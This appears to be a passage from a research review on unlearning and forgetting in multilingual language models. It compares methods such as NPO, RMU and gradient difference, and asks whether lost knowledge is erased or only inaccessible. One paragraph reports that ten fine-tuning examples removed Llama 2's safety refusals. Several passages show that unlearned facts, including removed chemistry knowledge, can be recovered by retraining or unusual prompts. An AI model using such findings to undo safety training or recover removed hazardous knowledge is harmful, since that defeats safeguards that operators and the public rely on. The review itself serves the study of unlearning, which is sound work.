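Before unlearning, the model gave exactly the right answer to about 70% of the questions about facts it was supposed to keep. After NPO, it still answered 68% correctly in the language used for unlearning, but only 28% in the other languages. With three variants of NPO, accuracy in the other languages was between 26% and 32%. This is strong evidence that unlearning in one language can badly damage knowledge in others, even when that knowledge seems intact in the language used for unlearning.

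This probably happened because the training included the facts to keep in only one language. In the other languages, the model wasn't trained to treat questions about Milton differently from questions about Helene. Xiang and colleagues also protected the retained facts only in the language of unlearning, but they trained their model to forget far fewer facts, and the authors it was meant to remember were not closely similar to those it was meant to forget. The damage in Llama may therefore depend more on how many facts were removed, and how similar they were to the retained facts, than on any similarity between languages.

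General ability also fell. On Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, Llama's average over the ten languages dropped from 81% to 57% after NPO. But a model can pass a general test in a language after losing much of what it recently learned in that language. In another part of the study, where the aim was to forget facts in only one language, a method that raises the loss on the forget set left the Belebele score at 79% but reduced correct answers about the neighbouring facts in other languages from 75% to 5%.

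Skow and colleagues report that unlearning in every language at once increased the damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in several languages.

### Closer languages did not suffer more

The experiments with UNLEARN allow the most direct comparison between closer and more distant languages. Lizzo and Heck used TOFU's utility measure, which combines nine scores for facts about the retained authors, real authors and the world. The table shows how much Llama 3's utility changed relative to its starting value in each language.

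| Tested in | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | −3% | −12% |
| Spanish | −14% | −2% |
| Italian | −15% | −11% |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | −22% | −32% |
| Hindi, Devanagari | −31% | −53% |

Unlearning in Spanish hurt Hindi more than Italian, the opposite of what we would expect if damage fell mainly on related languages. Hindi in Devanagari lost the most utility, even though unlearning in English had failed to remove the targeted facts there. Aya-23, an earlier model from the same series as Aya-Expanse, showed the same tendency after unlearning in English, with losses of 12% in Italian, 35% in Hindi in Devanagari and 46% in Chinese.

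The models had been weakest in the languages that lost most, and this weakness may matter more than the languages' distance from English. Utility is a harmonic mean, an average that depends heavily on the lowest score. If eight scores are 0.6 and the ninth is 0.01, their harmonic mean is 0.08. A language with one score near zero can therefore lose a large share of its utility when that score drops slightly.

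The same problem makes the most dramatic result in the study hard to interpret. After gradient difference in English, Llama 3's utility was 0.587 in English, but in Spanish it fell from 0.592 to 0.048. This could mean that its knowledge in Spanish had collapsed, or that just one of the nine scores had. Some of the published numbers may also contain errors, since the utility scores of Mixtral and Aya-23 after gradient difference in Spanish match to four decimal places in both English and Spanish. Aya-Expanse had no comparable drop when it forgot two authors instead of 20. Its utility in French fell only from 0.51 to 0.48 after gradient difference in English.

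## Is the lost knowledge erased or only out of reach?

After Llama 3 unlearned 20 invented authors in English, it also did worse on other questions in Hindi. It may have lost the answers, or it may still have them in its weights and fail to produce them. The same is unclear for the mathematics problems that reasoning models stop solving after refusal training. Psychologists call information available if it is still in memory and accessible if the person can retrieve it. Most of the words that bilinguals struggle to find in experiments are still available. To pass the third of the five tests, a model's missing answers would also have to be shown to be available.

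### How to tell the difference

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has erased the answer if the final weights would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from random variation in training:

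I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, and Y is the correct answer. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Since nobody can calculate this for a real model, Deeb and Roger retrained Llama 3 on 628 of the unlearned facts at a time and tested it on 157 others. Learning the year of one event does not help the model guess the year of an unrelated one, so any recovery on the tested facts must come from information that was still in the weights. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on the tested group returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure, but far from all of it.

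Facts that a model has learned through fine-tuning seem harder to recover after unlearning. The experiments with invented authors may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training.

Retraining on the forgotten facts is a weaker test, because the model may just learn them again. Researchers could check whether it learns them unusually fast, but they would need to compare it with a model that never knew them. They could also use a probe, a small program for reading a fact from the model's internal activity. Probes found little in models unlearned with RMU, the method that disrupts internal activity on the forget set, yet unusual prompts could still draw the information out. Recovering a fact shows that the knowledge survived, but failing to recover it may only mean that the researchers used the wrong method.

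Sometimes a model can recover knowledge that seems lost when the answer format changes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, and all twelve versions they compared scored lower on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Changing only the random seed could move a model's overall score by 7.7 points, so neither figure is reliable for a single model. But forgetting is unlikely to explain a drop that appeared in all twelve versions and disappeared when the format changed.

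Researchers can also change the language of the answer. When Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen on facts about the invented authors in English, it scored only 11 out of 100 on German questions. Instructing it to answer them in English raised the score by 61 points. The model had processed the German questions and retrieved the facts, but could not express them in German. The test came before any unlearning, so a low score in a language can reflect an access problem even when nothing has suppressed the knowledge.

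Testing a model in another language is less conclusive if it learned the facts in several languages. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) reports that some facts a model could no longer produce in one language were still available in languages not used for the unlearning. The model might have kept a single shared memory that it could no longer access in one language, or it might have lost one copy and kept another.

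### Spurious forgetting

The clearest case of hidden knowledge comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it the old task, which was to answer questions about them. The new task was to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people the model had never encountered.

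Within the first 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the old one fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies from the end of the new task. This test was stricter than the one behind the 10% figure, because it required the whole answer to be correct and not just the first token.

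Retraining could have improved the model's answers to the untouched questions only by helping it use what it already knew from the original statements. Zheng and colleagues call the ability to use this knowledge task alignment, and they describe performance as the sum of alignment and knowledge. Performance is not literally a sum, though, because a model with perfect alignment and no knowledge would still get these questions wrong.

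Something similar happened with refusals. After training on ten short examples that undermined its safety training, Llama 2 went from refusing every harmful test request to refusing none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because a model might learn to refuse from ten examples even if it had never done so before.

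Mathematical reasoning can disappear and return in the same way. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model on 579 worked solutions, repeated about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions shown once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. After twenty more updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, the first copy solved only 59%, while the second still solved 95%. Making the model think for longer recovered less than half of such losses, but five updates of reasoning training recovered nearly all. The original model solved 95% of the problems before any of this training, so those five updates did not have to teach it mathematics.

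The safety tax may be partly of this kind. The s1 recipe for training reasoning models also repeats a small set of worked solutions five times. But Sheikh found that five repetitions made a model only partly fragile, and training on refusals could do damage that training on everyday instructions does not.

### Why freezing the lower layers helps

A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent the forgetting by freezing the lower layers, leaving their weights unchanged while training the rest. After training on the new task, the model trained without freezing got 11% of the old answers completely right. Freezing the lowest seven layers, and stopping once the model had learned the new task, raised this to 44%. Accuracy on the new task stayed above 99% in both cases.

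They explain this with a simplified network that has L layers. If training changes each layer by at most ε, the change in the final output is at most:

L × ε × (1 + δ)^(L−1) × size of the input

δ is an upper limit on the size of each layer's weights. Each layer that changes adds to the total, and the later layers carry the change forward. If eight layers of a twelve-layer network are frozen, only four can contribute, which cuts the limit by about two-thirds.

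This limit is the same whichever eight layers stay fixed, so only measurements can justify choosing the lower ones. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within much the same set of directions as when the model learned the old task, which suggests that training was undoing that learning. Later steps moved the lower layers in nearly unrelated directions. Changes in the model's internal activity also seemed to start in the lower layers and spread upwards. Freezing these layers keeps the model processing questions roughly as before, so the upper layers can still retrieve the old answers.

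The result suggests that much of the forgetting came from a change in how the model handled questions rather than the loss of individual facts. But 44% is well below the 96% that retraining recovered, so freezing prevented only part of the forgetting. Keeping a fifth of the old questions in training worked better, at 77%. Freezing can also hinder new learning. In a test of editing facts in Llama 3, freezing one layer after the first round of edits raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing three layers from the start lowered it to 54%.

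### Temporary collapse and lasting erosion

Later work supports the idea of spurious forgetting but also shows its limits. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, with a separate set of possible answers for each group. For example, everyone in group A might come from one set of cities and everyone in group B from another. They then taught the model about new people whose answers all came from group B's set. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though it never saw group A again. Recall then slowly declined again.

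Facts about different people share part of their internal representation, because "the hometown of Anna" and "the hometown of Boris" ask for the same kind of thing. Learning about Boris therefore also changes how the model represents Anna. In a simplified network, the change in an old fact's representation at each moment is approximately:

change = −α × average error gradient of the new facts

α is the share of the representation that the facts have in common. When all the new answers come from B's cities, the gradients agree, and training pushes every hometown question towards those cities.

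Suppose the model gives Anna's true city, Boston, a score of 9. Another city in A's set scores 6, and Lima, which is in B's set, scores 5. A shift that adds 5 points to every city in B's set puts Lima first with 10. Boston still beats the other city in A's set, so the model has kept the information about Anna, and removing the shift brings the correct answer back. But if training also lowers Boston's own score from 9 to 4, both other cities beat Boston even after the shift is removed. Palit and colleagues found that a shared shift like the first change caused the collapse, while separate changes to individual facts, like the drop in Boston's score, built up slowly and caused the later decline.

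The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, a large shared shift leaves less room for information about individual people. This becomes a drawback once the model has learned the new people individually, and training then reduces the shift. In the simplified network, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent.

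They then tested OLMo 2, a language model with a billion parameters, on facts it had learned from real text. After the model learned random facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. After it learned who makes various real products, its recall never recovered by itself. The type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not remove it. Yet most of the old facts came back when the researchers removed a single direction from each weight update, which shows that a loss can last throughout training without the knowledge being erased.

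A similar shift might explain why the smaller Llama stopped answering in German. If training pushed the model towards English answers to many different questions, those could displace German answers even though the model's German was intact. This is speculation, since Palit and colleagues did not compare languages.

### Where does unlearning happen inside the network?

Xiang and colleagues looked for access failure in a multilingual setting. They gave Qwen the same question in two languages and measured how similar its internal activity was at each layer. Unlearning hardly changed this similarity in the early and middle layers, so the languages stayed aligned there. The clear differences appeared in the late layers, where the model turns an internal representation into words of a particular language.

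The measure is rough because even unrelated questions produce fairly similar activity. A second analysis gave less tidy results. On Chinese questions, the models before and after unlearning already differed clearly by the tenth layer. The unlearned model's activity did not return to that of a model that had never learned about the authors, which suggests that unlearning added a new change without reversing the original learning.

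Xiang and colleagues then adjusted the models' internal activity as they answered, without retraining them or giving them the forgotten answers. This recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Adjustments based on English questions also recovered some facts in the other languages, so the languages seem to share part of the suppression. The figures are upper bounds, since the researchers chose the adjustment strength that worked best on the facts they were testing. Random adjustments also helped a little, and the models had unlearned only two authors at a time, which is a small amount.

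Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) argue in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* that real erasure is possible if training targets the right layer. They used RMU to make Llama 3.1 forget high-school chemistry while keeping history and law. They trained it on examples in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing only one layer in each version of the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

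| Layer trained | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, Italian | History and law, English | History and law, Spanish | History and law, German | History and law, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 80 | 84 | 66 | 58 | 62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 63 | 43 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 77 | 63 | 49 | 61 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 64 | 56 | 59 |
| 30 | 86 | 76 | 84 | 66 | 58 | 62 |

Training layer 2 almost wiped out German and Italian answers about history and law, which the model was supposed to keep. The damage did not follow how closely related the languages are. Italian is much closer to Spanish and Portuguese than German is, yet both lost almost all their answers. Whether a language was included in the training mattered more, and neither German nor Italian was. These scores do not show whether a little training in German would have restored the answers.

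Li and colleagues say that training the middle layers removed the chemistry for good. Their evidence is that the probability of the correct answer, read directly from the model's internal activity, dropped from about 29% to 1.5% in English. But RMU works by disrupting that activity, so we would expect a low reading even if the facts survive elsewhere in the weights. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts they tested after RMU. A better check would be to retrain Li and colleagues' model on some of the chemistry and test it on the rest.

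The three sets of results point to different depths, but they need not conflict, because the experiments differed. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on thousands of new people, Xiang and colleagues removed a few dozen facts, and Li and colleagues chose in advance which layer could change. Xiang and colleagues also measured activity rather than weights, and a small change to the weights of a lower layer might have no visible effect until the model starts to form its answer.

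### When English suffers more than other languages

An earlier result suggested that an ability could become hard to reach in one language while remaining usable in another. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, published in 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied models fine-tuned mostly in English. Training the models to follow instructions weakened in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Training them on code weakened their reasoning in ordinary language. In both cases, translating the prompts into other languages recovered some of the lost ability.

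This fits their idea that fine-tuning biases how a model infers its task. Suppose a prompt lists three questions, each followed by its own first word, and ends with "What is the capital of France?" A model that follows the pattern answers "What", while a model fine-tuned on English instructions may answer "Paris". The fine-tuned model can still copy first words, but it treats the prompt as an ordinary question. Translating the prompt into another language makes this mistake less likely, because the fine-tuning was mostly in English.

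The benefit of translation is hard to reconcile with the idea that harm simply spreads from the language of training. If fine-tuning had destroyed the ability in English and the damage had then spread, translation should not have helped, particularly since models of that period were usually weaker outside English. The other languages may also have been harmed, but English lost more.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned to use software tools. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 70.8% to 62.2% in English, while its Spanish score improved and its Bengali score stayed about the same. The study did not test whether the English ability could be recovered.

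The opposite happened when Llama 3.1 was trained to unlearn facts about recent events. It lost more of the similar facts in other languages than in the training language, the only one in which the training had protected them. Instruction tuning, by contrast, can replace an old habit in English and leave it unchanged in other languages.

### When the loss appears to be real

More aggressive training can do damage that retraining does not repair. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gave a 6-billion-parameter model 100 unlearning requests in a row, using a method that raises the model's loss on the unwanted text. They then briefly retrained it on that text. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

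| Learning rate | Forget set: before → after unlearning → after retraining | Retain set: before → after unlearning → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge survived, since the model saw that text again. The retain set is better evidence because the retraining did not include it, and accuracy on it still recovered almost completely at the two lower learning rates. The side effects of unlearning at those rates were therefore mostly a loss of access to knowledge the model still had. At the highest rate, the model could not relearn even the text it was retrained on. Longer retraining might have helped, but the model would then have been learning the material again more than regaining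 access to it.

Before any retraining, accuracy had collapsed in all three cases, so it was a poor guide to which losses would last. The model's internal activity was a better guide, having moved more than ten times as far from its original state at the highest rate as at the middle one. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) proposes a fixed cutoff for this kind of change, above which forgetting counts as real. But Xu and colleagues warn that the boundary depends on the task and the unlearning method, so one cutoff is unlikely to work everywhere.

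Erasing chosen facts without badly damaging the rest of the model is much harder. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave the facts recoverable or to do too much damage. Xu and colleagues found one possible exception, in which accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after retraining. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, and the retraining used unrelated text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

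The slow erosion in Palit and colleagues' experiments shows that ordinary fine-tuning can also cause lasting loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that models forget much less if their training includes text they generated themselves before learning the new task, but only if they have enough capacity. Most of its experiments used very small models, with up to 46 million parameters. A large model might keep knowledge that the same training would erase from a small one.

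Some claims of lost access also rest on weak evidence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting as lost access because models still gave a high probability to one statement of each fact, but it acknowledges that it did not show that the forgotten facts were recoverable.

### Does recovery imply inhibition?

If a model had inhibited knowledge, we would expect that knowledge to be hidden, but other processes can hide knowledge too. In Palit and colleagues' simplified network, no mechanism detects a competing answer and suppresses it. Training on the new facts moves the old ones along with them, and further training moves the old ones partly back. This somewhat resembles inhibition, because the model at first gives A's cities some probability as answers for the new people, and training lowers that probability. But the same rule that teaches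 the model the correct cities also causes this drop.

Palit and colleagues cite earlier examples of this kind of recovery. In experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, small neural networks relearned old material unusually fast, or recovered forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones. Those networks had no separate control process either.

The same problem arises in research on retrieval-induced forgetting in people. The forgotten word is still in memory whether the cause is inhibition or blocking, so psychologists could not determine which explanation is right by showing that the word can be recalled again.

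When a model has learned to say "I don't know", its failure to give the correct answer may be closer to blocking, because it has learned a strong competing answer. Other unlearning methods directly lower the probability of the correct answer, which seems more like inhibition. But Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern of recovery with both kinds of method, so recovery can't be used to tell these explanations apart in models either.
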